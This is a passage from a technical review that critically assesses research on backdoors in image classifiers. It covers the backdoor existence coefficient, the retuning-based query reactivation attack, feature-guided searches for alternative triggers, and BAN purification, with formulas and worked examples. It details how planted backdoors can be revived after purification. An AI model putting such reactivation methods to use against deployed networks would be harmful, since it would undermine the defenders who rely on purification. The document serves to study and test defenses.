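For this, Zhu and colleagues define the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares three networks: the backdoored model $A$, the purified model $D$ made from it, and a clean model $C$. The coefficient is 1 if the backdoor neurons in $D$ behave exactly as they did in $A$, and 0 if they behave no more like those in $A$ than the neurons in $C$ do. Computing it takes three steps.

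Zhu and colleagues first find the neurons in the backdoored model that respond to the trigger. They score each neuron by its trigger-activated change, which is how much its output changes when the trigger is added to an image. (A "neuron" here is one channel of a convolutional layer, and its output for each image is a map of values.) They pick the high-scoring neurons in each layer, then take the neurons with the same indices from the purified and clean models.

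**Comparing the activations.** They run a set of triggered images through all three networks and record the outputs of the chosen neurons. For each layer this gives one matrix per network, with a row for each image. They compare the matrices by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between networks. In its linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

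where $X$ and $Y$ are the two matrices after subtracting the mean of each column, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is near 1 when images that look alike to one network also look alike to the other, and near 0 when the two networks group the images in unrelated ways.

**Normalising.** Let $S_{D,A}$ be the similarity between the purified and the backdoored model in one layer, and $S_{C,A}$ that between the clean and the backdoored model. The coefficient is the average over all $N$ layers of

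$$\frac{S_{D,A}-S_{C,A}}{S_{A,A}-S_{C,A}}.$$

$S_{A,A}$ compares the backdoored model with itself, so it equals 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one layer the purified model has a similarity of 0.85 to the backdoored model and the clean model has a similarity of 0.40. The layer scores (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which means the purified model has moved a quarter of the way from the backdoored model to the clean one. If the network had only one other layer, with a score of 0.55, the network's coefficient would be the average of the two scores, 0.65.

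Calculating the coefficient requires the trigger, the backdoored model and a comparable clean model. An ordinary defender checking a downloaded network doesn't have all three, so the coefficient is a tool for researchers.

### High coefficients and low success rates

Zhu and colleagues find that the coefficient stays high after purification even where the original trigger's ASR is close to zero, and conclude that the backdoors lie dormant. The coefficient is notably high for FST, which they attribute to its re-initialised final layer, and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, which they attribute to those methods' resemblance to adversarial training. They also plot the activations of the last four convolutional layers, with neurons sorted by trigger-activated change. Much the same neurons are active in the purified and backdoored models.

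They then test whether the coefficient predicts reactivation. For each backdoor attack, they correlate the purified models' coefficients with the success of the white-box search, and in most cases the correlation is strong. They suggest that the coefficient can therefore indicate how secure a model is.

Each correlation is computed from six points, one for each purification method. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

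The success rates also vary little. For Blended, all six white-box results are between 98.4% and 99.9%, so even a perfect correlation would explain a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. For Input-Aware, the single low result, against i-BAU, largely determines the correlation. For WaNet, one of the six points is the Neural Cleanse model, whose backdoor was never disabled.

Averaged over attacks, the coefficient doesn't separate the methods well either. FST has a high coefficient and FT-SAM a relatively low one, but the white-box search works about equally well against both. The clean model belongs on the same graph. Its coefficient is 0 by definition, and the search reaches 85% on it.

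Where the coefficient and the success rate are correlated, training against perturbations may be the cause. It changes a network's features, which lowers the coefficient, and makes the network harder to fool, which lowers the success rate. SAU and i-BAU would then score low on both measures regardless of how much of the backdoor they had removed.

### What the coefficient doesn't measure

CKA subtracts each neuron's mean output before comparing the models, and every image in the comparison contains the trigger. Any response that is the same for all triggered images therefore disappears from the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a backdoor neuron outputs 8, 9 and 10 on three triggered images in the backdoored model, and 0, 1 and 2 on the same images in the purified one. Purification has removed nearly all of the neuron's response, but subtracting the means turns both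 sets of outputs into −1, 0 and 1, so their similarity is 1, the maximum.

The activation plots partly address this worry because they show the neurons' actual output. Recomputing trigger-activated change in the purified model would be a more systematic check of how strongly the neurons still respond to the trigger.

A purified model's errors can also show that it still responds to the trigger. In the tests with 45% clean accuracy, *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* reports that SAU cut the ASR of BadNets to 0.00%. The purified model classified 40% of ordinary images correctly, but only 6% of triggered ones. A small patch hides little of the picture, so the trigger must still have had a large effect on the network. This shows that a model can react strongly to the trigger even when the ASR is zero, but not that a perturbation could restore the target class.

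### Shared ancestry

A purified model starts from the backdoored model's weights, which the defender then changes, often only a little. The clean model comes from a separate training run. One would therefore expect the purified model to resemble the backdoored model more than the clean model does, in all its neurons, including the backdoor neurons. A high coefficient may reflect this shared starting point and be only weak evidence about the backdoor.

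The way the coefficient selects neurons makes the problem worse. Neuron 17 in the purified model is the backdoored model's neuron 17 after some further training, but neuron 17 in the clean model has no particular relation to either, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. The coefficient thus compares a carefully chosen group of neurons in the backdoored model with the same neurons in the purified model, but with a more or less random group in the clean model.

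The easiest check is to recompute the coefficient with neurons that barely respond to the trigger. If they score as high as the backdoor neurons, the coefficient is measuring the general similarity between the defended model and the backdoored model it was made from.

A more convincing control would replace the clean model with one that is related to the backdoored model but never had the backdoor. An experimenter could train a clean model, fine-tune a copy of it on poisoned data, and then purify that copy. The clean parent and the purified model would each be one round of training away from the backdoored model. If the purified model's backdoor neurons were still much closer to the backdoored model's than the parent's were, shared ancestry couldn't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues already have networks of this kind from their CLIP experiment, where they planted the backdoor by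 further training OpenAI's published model. Their main analysis includes neither check, and no later study appears to have run them.

The same objection applies to the transfer attack, because the substitute models and the target share their parent model's ordinary weaknesses as well as whatever is left of the backdoor. The clean-model comparison covers only the white-box and query-only searches. One could test the transfer result by fine-tuning several copies of a single clean model, fitting a perturbation to some of them, and trying it on the others. If it transferred just as well, ordinary shared weaknesses could explain the transfer attack's average of 87% without any backdoor.

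### Comparing two perturbations in one model

In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the perturbed trigger with a general universal adversarial perturbation, which doesn't start from the trigger. Both perturbations target the same models, purified by i-BAU and FT-SAM, so the models' origins can't favour either one.

They find that the perturbed trigger activates the network much as the original backdoor did, while the general perturbation activates it quite differently. An attacker who starts from the original trigger also finds a successful perturbation more easily and quickly, and that perturbation withstands random noise better than a general one.

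This is better evidence than the coefficient, but the similarity may come from the input alone. An image with the perturbed trigger still contains the original trigger, while an image with the general perturbation doesn't, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even when the output labels differ. The missing comparison is with the plain trigger in the purified model, where it no longer produces the target class. If its activations resemble the original backdoor's just as closely, the resemblance comes from the trigger's presence in the image. If they resemble it much less, and the perturbation restores both the resemblance and the target label, then the perturbation has very probably revived the old mechanism.

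The head start from the original trigger has a similar weakness. The budget doesn't count the trigger's own changes, so an attacker who starts with the trigger changes the image more in total. Running both searches on a clean model would show how much this extra change helps the attack.

Abad and colleagues instead make the search favour perturbations that move the network's features in the same direction as the trigger. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, show that such a direction can be causal. Deleting it from the weights of 33 backdoored models cut the average ASR from 98% to 7% and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. Deleting it from a purified model would be a good test of reactivation, because a perturbed trigger that depended on the old backdoor should stop working, while an ordinary adversarial example should be largely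 unaffected.

### Adversarial examples in backdoored models

Older research suggests that the two explanations overlap. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial examples for a backdoored model activate the same subset of neurons as images with the trigger. Planting a backdoor thus changes which adversarial examples the model has. They used this observation to build a method that removes the backdoor with untargeted adversarial examples (those designed to produce any wrong label), and tested it against five backdoor attacks.

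Some defenders have used the same effect. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier method in which a network's owner plants a "trapdoor" in it. Attackers who later search for adversarial examples tend to find ones whose features in the network resemble the trapdoor's, so the owner can detect them.

Karayalçin and colleagues review findings that adversarial examples for backdoored models tend to be classified as the target class. When the search starts from an image with the trigger and looks for any change of label, it tends to restore the image's original class. One possible explanation is that a trigger is a special case of a non-robust feature, a superficial pattern in the training data that happens to predict the label. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit naturally occurring patterns of this kind, and an attacker who poisons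 the data adds an unusually strong one.

On this view, a search can end up using the backdoor without any information about it, because it follows the easiest route to the target class, and in a backdoored network that is often the one the attacker planted. Some of the successes on purified models therefore plausibly use the old backdoor. How many do depends on how much of that route remains after purification, but most of these studies examined backdoored models before purification.

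One simple test for a purified model is to run an untargeted search and measure what share of the errors fall in the old target class. A targeted search ends in that class because the attacker chose it, while an untargeted search can end in any wrong class. If a clean CIFAR-10 model's errors were spread evenly, about 11% would fall in each of the nine wrong classes. If 60% of a purified model's errors fell in the old target class, the backdoor would be the likely cause. Real errors aren't spread evenly, since networks confuse cats with dogs more often than with ships, so the experimenter would have to compare the share with that of a clean model.

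Retuning also provides evidence that purified weights retain something of the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the reactivation attack, retuned models that had been purified with BTI-DBF, ANP or SAU. The attack success rate rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted the same retuning. The purified models' descent from backdoored ones doesn't weaken this evidence, because if a network relearns the backdoor quickly due to what it inherited from its backdoored parent, that inheritance is the residue in question.

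But retuning changes the weights, so the residue it reveals may not be what a perturbation exploits when the weights stay fixed. Min and colleagues try to connect the two by using a retuned model to guide the search for a perturbation and penalizing perturbations that also affect a clean model.

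## Turning a retuned copy into input perturbations

The retuning attack briefly fine-tunes a purified model and needs only one to ten triggered images, depending on the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Min and colleagues, it raised the average ASR over five purification methods and four backdoors from 2% to 91%, while a clean model retuned in the same way reached 8% at most. The comparison only works with very few triggered images, because retuning with more can teach a clean model the backdoor too. With ten BadNets images instead of five, the clean model's ASR would rise significantly.

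An attacker who can only submit inputs can't retune the deployed model. Min and colleagues therefore propose the Query-based Reactivation Attack (QRA), in which the attacker retunes a copy of the purified model so that the backdoor works again in the copy. The attacker then trains a small network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for each image. The unretuned model should give the same output for the perturbed image as the copy gives for the original.

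### Imitating the copy

Write $p(W;x)$ for the class probabilities that a network with weights $W$ assigns to image $x$. The purified model has weights $W_p$, the retuned copy has weights $W_r$, and $\phi_\theta(x)$ is the generator's output for the image. The first version of the attack trains the generator's own weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(W_r;\,x)\,\big\|\,p(W_p;\,x+\varepsilon\,\phi_\theta(x))\big)\Big].$$

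KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The generator's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget of 16/255.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that for a frog image with the checkerboard, the copy assigns a probability of 0.95 to "airplane" and 0.05 to "frog", while the purified model assigns 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is 1.99. If a perturbation changes the purified model's probabilities to 0.90 for "airplane" and 0.10 for "frog", the divergence falls to 0.02.

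The generator trains for 50 epochs on 500 clean and 500 triggered images. The copy still classifies clean images correctly because nearly all of its retuning images were clean. Both networks therefore already classify a frog without the checkerboard as a frog, so the generator does best on that image by not changing the classification.

The generator is a simple three-layer network with 1,024 neurons in each internal layer. It takes an image as a list of 3,072 values and returns a list of the same length, which requires seven or eight million weights. Training it requires the most computation. Afterwards, the attacker gets each new perturbation by running the generator once, whereas Square Attack and projected gradient descent repeat their search for every image unless the attacker settles for a universal perturbation.

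### A penalty for fooling the wrong model

The first version also fooled clean models. Min and colleagues suspect that the generator recovers the reactivated trigger inaccurately, and that its output then acts on a clean model much like an adversarial example.

This is unsurprising given the formula. If the copy assigns probability 1 to the airplane class for a triggered image, the divergence reduces to $-\log p_t$, the cross-entropy loss for the target class. An ordinary targeted attack minimises the same loss. The budget of 16 steps is twice the usual one for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, and perturbations that fool one network often fool others trained on similar data.

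The second version adds a penalty for perturbations that fool a network without the backdoor. An attacker may not have a suitable clean model, so Min and colleagues make a stand-in by exact purification. They fine-tune the backdoored model for 20 epochs on clean images, after adding the real trigger to 10% of them and keeping the correct labels. This trains the network to classify a frog with a checkerboard as a frog. Ordinary defenders can't do this because they don't know the trigger, but it works well as a benchmark. It left an average ASR of 1.3% on CIFAR-10, and retuning raised that only to 2.2%.

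With $W_e$ for the weights of the exactly purified model and $y$ for the image's true class, the full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(W_r;x)\,\big\|\,p(W_p;x+\varepsilon\phi_\theta(x))\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(W_e;x+\varepsilon\phi_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2 for most backdoors and 0.1 for the clean-label attack. If the stand-in gives the perturbed frog a probability of 0.1 for "frog", the penalty is 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.46, compared with 0.02 at a probability of 0.9. The generator therefore has to find a perturbation that makes the purified model classify the frog as "airplane" while the exactly purified model still classifies it as "frog".

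### Results and a later rerun

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, QRA raised the average ASR of purified models by 66 points, from 2% with the original triggers to about 68%. The retuned copies had reached 91%, so the perturbations recovered about three quarters of the gain from retuning.

Perturbing images without the trigger rarely made a purified model return the target class, and perturbing triggered images rarely made a clean model return it. Min and colleagues conclude that the generator's pattern accurately reflects the weight changes that reactivate the backdoor and is not a typical adversarial perturbation.

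Perturbations transferred to other purification methods succeed 32% of the time on average. This is less than half the success rate on the models the generator was trained for, but far above the 2% for the unmodified triggers.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues later repeated both attacks with nearly the same settings and a wider choice of ten backdoors. Their averages on CIFAR-10 are lower:

| Purification method | Original trigger | After retuning | QRA |
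|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| Exact purification | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

RNP is another pruning method. Across the four ordinary methods in the table, QRA adds 18 to 35 points, compared with 66 in the original experiment. Path-Aware Minimization, the defense that Min and colleagues propose, held QRA to 31%.

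Failed purifications leave QRA less to gain, but they explain only part of the shortfall. BTI-DBF, for example, left Blended at 83%, and the perturbation then lowered it to 77%. But in the 24 of 40 cases where purification had brought the original trigger to 10% or less, QRA still raises the average only from 3% to 35%.

How a model is purified seems to matter a good deal. Min and colleagues found that retuning brought BadNets back to 100% after ANP, while Zhu, Wei and colleagues got only 3.6% from retuning and 2.4% from QRA. One likely reason is that the second group pruned more heavily. ANP lowered the clean accuracy of the first group's BadNets model by 0.3 points and that of the second group's by almost four, so the heavier pruning may have removed more of the backdoor along with some useful neurons.

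The gap between the two attacks is largest for SAU, where retuning reaches 78% and QRA only 46%. For the other three ordinary methods, the gap is between 6 and 12 points. SAU's general hardening would explain this, because a perturbation has to overcome the hardening, while retuning changes the weights and can undo it. If so, SAU's models hold at least as much of the backdoor as the other methods' models but are harder to manipulate through the input.

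Exact purification also gives different results under the two attacks. Its 10% average after retuning comes almost entirely from two backdoors, SSBA and Refool, which uses a reflection in the image as its trigger. Retuning brought Refool back to 71%, even though the defender had used the real trigger, but QRA reached only 4%. The generator therefore had a strong backdoor to imitate in the retuned copy. Either the exactly purified model had no weakness that a perturbation within the budget could exploit, or the penalty hindered the attack, since it presumably protects the same kind of model that QRA was attacking. Either way, successful retuning doesn't guarantee that a perturbation can restore the backdoor.

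### What the attacker needs before the first query

In their abstract, Min and colleagues write that QRA reactivates the backdoor by "merely querying purified models". This describes the attack itself, in which the attacker submits a perturbed image to the deployed model without changing its weights, but not how the attacker obtained the perturbation.

The attacker needs the purified model's weights both to retune a copy of it and to train the generator, because each generator update depends on how the purified model's output changes with its input. An attacker could estimate those changes from queries, but the paper doesn't describe how. The penalty requires another network, the exactly purified one, which the attacker makes from the original backdoored model and the real trigger. The attacker does all of this before first querying the deployed model.

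QRA is therefore a white-box attack by the usual definitions, though it leaves the weights unchanged. The query-only search of Zhu and colleagues fits the name better because it uses only the purified model's output scores. Its success rates aren't directly comparable with QRA's, because it looks for one perturbation that works on every image and has no copy to imitate.

Later work has nonetheless repeated the description. Zhu, Wei and colleagues present QRA as the attack of someone who has no access to the training data, the purification procedure or the model's parameters. But their configuration follows the original implementation, with a generator trained on 500 clean and 500 triggered CIFAR-10 images. A defense that passes this test has resisted an attacker with far more information than their threat model allows. That makes the test harder for the defense, which is fine for a security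 evaluation, but it gives little evidence of how often an attacker limited to queries would succeed.

A realistic version of the attack is a transfer attack. Someone who published a backdoored model can purify their own copy, retune it, build the stand-in and train the generator without contacting the defender.

For this attacker, the 32% transfer rate is a better guide than the 68%, because it measures success when the defender used a different purification method. Even if the defender used the same method, the two models would differ, because the defender has different clean images and a different random seed. The success rate might then fall between the two figures, but Min and colleagues don't report that case. They call the transfer experiment an initial investigation and see considerable room to improve the attack.

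A 32% success rate is still a serious problem for many uses. An attacker who can send several different images needs only one to work, and a failed attempt may look like an ordinary misclassification. The attack would be less useful to someone with one chance, such as a person trying to get past a face-recognition gate with a single photograph.

### Low success rates that the training asked for

The low ASR on clean models is the main evidence that QRA uses the old backdoor, but the attack's design weakens this evidence. The generator was trained to fail on a stand-in for clean models, so its failure on real clean models is partly to be expected. Min and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to keep ASR high on purified models while reducing it on clean ones, so the clean models were not an independent test of the attack.

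The result rules out the explanation that the trigger and the perturbation together look like an airplane to any network, because the clean models would then have predicted "airplane" too. The perturbation must exploit something that the purified model has and the clean models lack.

A perturbation can satisfy the full objective without using the backdoor. Two networks with different training histories make somewhat different mistakes, and the objective directs the optimiser towards inputs on which only the purified model errs. The perturbation may therefore exploit an accidental weakness in the purified model that the stand-in doesn't share.

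A more convincing control would apply the same method to a clean model. The experimenter would train the generator to make one clean model reproduce the retuned copy's outputs, and penalise success on a second clean model. If the generator worked on the first model for 68% of triggered images and rarely worked on the second, the method wouldn't need a backdoor to succeed selectively. If it worked on the first for only 10%, the backdoor would be a much better explanation for the original result. Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu, Wei and colleagues include this experiment.

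As a control, Zhu and colleagues run a fresh search on each clean model, which measures whether that model can be fooled. Min and colleagues instead test whether perturbations fitted to a purified model also fool a clean one. A clean model could easily be fooled by a fresh search but not by transferred perturbations, so the high clean-model rates that Zhu and colleagues report don't conflict with the low ones that Min and colleagues report.

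The low ASR on perturbed images without the trigger is even weaker evidence. Half of the generator's training images had no trigger, and on these the objective rewarded it for preserving the correct answer. The generator also takes the whole image as input, so it could learn to recognise the checkerboard, output an ordinary adversarial perturbation when it is present, and output something harmless when it isn't. The same results could then occur even if the purified model had no remaining sensitivity to the trigger.

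An experimenter could easily check this by computing the perturbation for a triggered frog image and adding it to the same image without the checkerboard. If the purified model still classified the image as "airplane", the trigger would have mattered only to the generator. If the model classified it as "frog", the misclassification would require both the trigger and the perturbation, as expected if the old backdoor were involved.

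The objective also cannot establish the conclusion that the perturbation depicts the weight changes made by retuning. Training compares only the final outputs, which on CIFAR-10 are ten probabilities per image, and many different internal computations can produce the same ten probabilities. A direct test would compare the copy's activations on plain triggered images with the purified model's activations on the perturbed versions.

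The generator may not need the copy. Where the copy assigns nearly all its probability to the target class, its output contains almost no information beyond the label "airplane". One could drop the copy, train the generator towards that label on triggered images and towards the true label on clean ones, and keep the penalty. If this worked equally well, the attacker would save a step, and the claim that QRA translates weight changes into perturbations would lose most of its support. If it worked much worse, the outputs where the copy spreads its probability across more classes must contain some useful information about the backdoor.

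The transfer result is better evidence for the backdoor than either of the low success rates, although Min and colleagues present it mainly as a sign of practical danger. The objection about shared ancestry is weaker here because the exactly purified stand-in comes from the same backdoored network as the other models. A perturbation that relied on a weakness shared by all these models would tend to fool the stand-in too, which the penalty discourages. A perturbation that fools several of the other models but not the stand-in plausibly relies on something that exact purification removed and the ordinary methods left behind.

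This argument has a gap, because the generator trained against that stand-in and may have learned to avoid fooling it specifically. One could test this by making a second exactly purified model from different clean images and keeping it out of the generator's training. If the transferred perturbations fooled this model on only 2% of triggered images, but fooled the other purified models on 32%, an accidental difference between networks would be an implausible explanation. If they fooled it on about 30%, the transfer would not be evidence about the backdoor.

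### Defenses left out of the additional tests

Min and colleagues also tested QRA with BadNets and Blended at other poisoning rates and on two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. They report that QRA works in these settings too, but they left out the defenses whose ASR was low after retuning, because QRA is hard to evaluate on them. If a retuned copy still outputs "frog", the generator has no target-class output to match.

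The published retuning results suggest which cases these were. With only 1% of the training data poisoned, retuning brought Blended's ASR back to just 0.8% after ANP. On ResNet-50, it brought BadNets's ASR back to 18% after i-BAU. The defenses held up well against retuning in both cases, so leaving such cases out makes the attack look more generally effective than it is. The main result doesn't have this problem, since every retuned copy in that experiment had an ASR of at least 55%.

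An estimate of how often QRA succeeds should include the omitted cases, probably as failures. Zhu, Wei and colleagues include such cases in their averages, which helps explain why their figures are lower. For instance, after BTI-DBF, both retuning and QRA left SSBA at 2.3%.

Counting them as successes for the defenses would be premature. A low ASR after retuning means that this attack has little to imitate, but a search that aims directly at the target class doesn't need a copy. QRA also sometimes reaches a higher ASR than the copy it imitates. In the rerun, the copy made from the ANP model classified 28% of images with the Blended trigger as the target class, while the perturbations made the unretuned model do so for 37%.

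## Finding different triggers for the same backdoor

An attacker can start from clean images instead of the old trigger, as Abad and colleagues do, and search for an alternative trigger. This is a pattern that differs from the training trigger but produces the same backdoored behaviour. If a purified model still responds to such patterns, the defender has removed one trigger but left others that work. Earlier research had found alternative triggers in unpurified backdoored networks.

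### Patches made without the original trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked whether an attacker could exploit a backdoor that someone else had planted. This attacker has the poisoned classifier and some test images, but not the trigger or the training data.

Adversarial examples for an ordinary network look like noise to a person. Sun and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier and took the classifier's most common prediction over many noisy copies of each image. Large adversarial perturbations computed against this smoothed classifier contained visible shapes, and when the classifier was poisoned, they often contained dense spots in the trigger's colours. A person then cropped one of these spots, or picked a colour from it, to make a 30-by-30-pixel patch and pasted it onto other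 images.

On six ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, the patches had an average ASR of 89%, compared with 80% for the original triggers and 14% for randomly cropped patches. The 89% appears to include only the best patch for each classifier, so a typical patch probably did somewhat worse. Some of the successful patches looked nothing like the original trigger.

The method rarely worked on clean classifiers, even though adversarial patches exist for them too. In a user study, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used it on classifiers from TrojAI, a benchmark for backdoor detection. Their patches had an ASR of 97% on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. This 91-point gap is far larger than the gaps of 3 to 31 points that Zhu and colleagues found between purified and clean models.

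Sun and colleagues tested only backdoors with patch triggers, and a person had to choose the suspicious region. They didn't purify any of the classifiers, so their results don't show whether purification disables the alternative triggers along with the original.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues work with a network's features, the numbers that it computes from an image just before the final classification layer. Their networks have 512 of them. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the features of image $x$. They average the features over correctly classified clean images, which gives $\mu^{\mathrm{clean}}$, and over the same images with the trigger, which gives $\mu^{\mathrm{trig}}$. The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

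$$d=\frac{\mu^{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu^{\mathrm{clean}}}{\|\mu^{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu^{\mathrm{clean}}\|_2}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network has two features instead of 512. Two frog images have the features (1, 2) and (3, 4), with a mean of (2, 3). Adding the checkerboard changes their features to (5, 4) and (7, 8), with a mean of (6, 6). The trigger moves the mean by (4, 3), which has length 5, so $d$ = (0.8, 0.6).

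Abad and colleagues tested the direction $d$ on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor by moving the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along it, without changing the images. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the way to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. The final layer of this backdoored network therefore responds strongly to the direction. They don't report the same test for a purified network.

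Karayalçin and colleagues computed a similar difference of means in vision transformers, a different kind of image network. When they added it to the models' internal activations on clean images, the models returned the target class for 94% of the images. Subtracting it from the activations on triggered images restored the correct label for 54%.

### Rewarding the label and the direction

The feature-guided attack (FGA) looks for an image $x$ that maximises

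$$J(x)=-\mathrm{CE}(f(x),t)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle.$$

The first term is large when the model gives the target class $t$ a high probability. The second is the inner product of the features with the backdoor direction $d$, so it grows as the features move in that direction. The weight $\beta$ is 1 in the main experiments. The attacker adds a little random noise to a clean image, then runs 200 steps of projected gradient ascent on $J$, with a separate perturbation for each image.

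The main experiments use a perturbation budget of 32/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, twice QRA's and four times the budget most common in CIFAR-10 research.

To continue the example, suppose that the network's score for "airplane" exceeds its score for "frog" by $2z_1-7$, where $z_1$ is the first feature. The table compares the first frog image with three ways of perturbing it:

| Features | Probability of "airplane" | Cross-entropy | Inner product with $d$ | $J$ |
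|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), unperturbed | 0.01 | 5.01 | 2.0 | −3.01 |
| (5, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 3.95 |
| (5, 5) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 6.95 |
| (3, 8) | 0.27 | 1.31 | 7.2 | 5.89 |

An ordinary targeted attack minimises only the cross-entropy, so it scores (5, 0) and (5, 5) equally. FGA scores (5, 5) higher because it lies further along the backdoor direction. But FGA also scores (3, 8) above (5, 0), although the model still classifies (3, 8) as a frog. Abad and colleagues write that FGA ensures the use of the backdoor, but the objective merely rewards movement along $d$, and enough of that movement can outweigh missing the target label.

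### The claimed existence proof

Abad and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove theoretically that alternative triggers exist and inevitably follow from backdoor training. The paper contains a definition, an assumption and an informal argument, but no theorem or proof.

A trigger is defined as any transformation that changes an image by no more than a small distance and makes the model return the target class with high probability. Both triggers and models are assumed to be robust, meaning that most small perturbations of a triggered image leave it in the target class and most small perturbations of a clean image leave it correctly classified. A trigger needs this robustness to survive JPEG compression, for example.

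The assumption is about most small perturbations, so it allows for exceptions such as the trigger, which is a small perturbation of a clean image that does change the label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random perturbation typically has only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 2%, of its length along any one direction, so random noise almost never resembles the trigger.

If most slightly perturbed versions of the trigger work, each of them is an alternative trigger. But they are all near-copies of the original, and the claim is about patterns that look different.

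The trigger shifts an image's features mostly along the direction $d$, and the final layer gives that direction a large weight in the target class's score. Any other change to the image that causes a similar shift should also raise the score. Many different changes should cause such a shift, because the network reduces 3,072 input values to 512 features.

For a purely linear feature extractor, one could turn this argument into a proof. The image changes that leave all 512 features untouched would form a space of at least 2,560 dimensions, and adding any of them to the trigger would give a new trigger with exactly the same effect. But real networks aren't linear, and counting dimensions doesn't show that any of the new triggers fits within a perturbation budget. The argument also applies to clean networks, which reduce their inputs in the same way, so many different inputs give them the features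 of an airplane. Purification complicates the argument further by changing both the features and the final layer. The argument makes alternative triggers plausible, but only experiments can show that they exist within a given budget in a purified model.

Mu and colleagues prove a theorem about a narrower question. They consider a linear classifier with a backdoor whose trigger is a fixed pattern added to the image, and they assume that the classifier labels the clean training images perfectly and by a wide margin. The share of an untargeted adversarial perturbation's length that lies along the trigger then has a minimum, which approaches 38% as the margin grows, compared with 2% for random noise. In this simple case, an ordinary search partly rediscovers the original trigger, but the theorem doesn't show that it finds a different one.

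### Guided and unguided searches

Abad and colleagues planted BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (same image size, but 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, poisoning 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data. Before any purification, FGA had an average ASR of 93% over the 24 combinations of backdoor, network and dataset at 10% poisoning.

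Ordinary projected gradient descent towards the target class does just as well. These are the averages over the four backdoors for ResNet-18, with the same budget of 32/255:

| Dataset | Ordinary search | FGA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 89.1% | 86.7% |

The ordinary search equals or beats FGA in all twelve cases, apparently with 20 steps instead of 200. An attacker also needs only the target label to run it, whereas FGA requires the original trigger to compute the backdoor direction. Abad and colleagues suggest that guidance becomes more valuable as images get larger. The results at this budget suggest the opposite, since FGA is furthest behind on Tiny ImageNet.

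They see FGA's main contribution as a way of checking that a trigger uses the backdoor.

They also ran an untargeted search with a budget of 8/255, and the target class was among the least common wrong answers. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, it accounted for about 1% of the images. This conflicts with the results of Mu and colleagues, who tested several kinds of trigger, including WaNet, and found that at least 40% of untargeted adversarial examples for backdoored models were classified as the target class. In their clean models, the errors were spread evenly across classes.

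Abad and colleagues attribute their result to distance. An untargeted search crosses the nearest class boundary, and the backdoor region may be far from most images. Differences in training may also matter. Their WaNet backdoor was weak, with an ASR of only 60% on that network. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though, because BadNets had an ASR of 97% and the untargeted search did not favor its target class either. An untargeted search is an unreliable test for leftover backdoors, since it missed these while they were fully active.

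### How BAN purifies a model

Abad and colleagues then attacked models purified by three methods. The first was trigger-aware unlearning, in which the defender knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. This closely resembles the exact purification of Min and colleagues. The second was NAD, here with a teacher network trained on unpoisoned data. The third was BAN, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the alternative-trigger paper.

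BAN perturbs the network's weights instead of its input. It multiplies each neuron's weights $w$ by $1+\delta$ and its bias $b$ by $1+\xi$, where $\delta$ and $\xi$ are small values chosen to maximize the network's error on clean images. With a noise limit of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.50 can become anything from 0.45 to 0.55. Noise on backdoor neurons tends to push images into the target class, while noise on ordinary neurons tends to cause errors of every kind. The defender can thus activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

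The defender then fine-tunes the model to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \mathcal{L}(w,b)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)w,\,(1+\xi)b\big).$$

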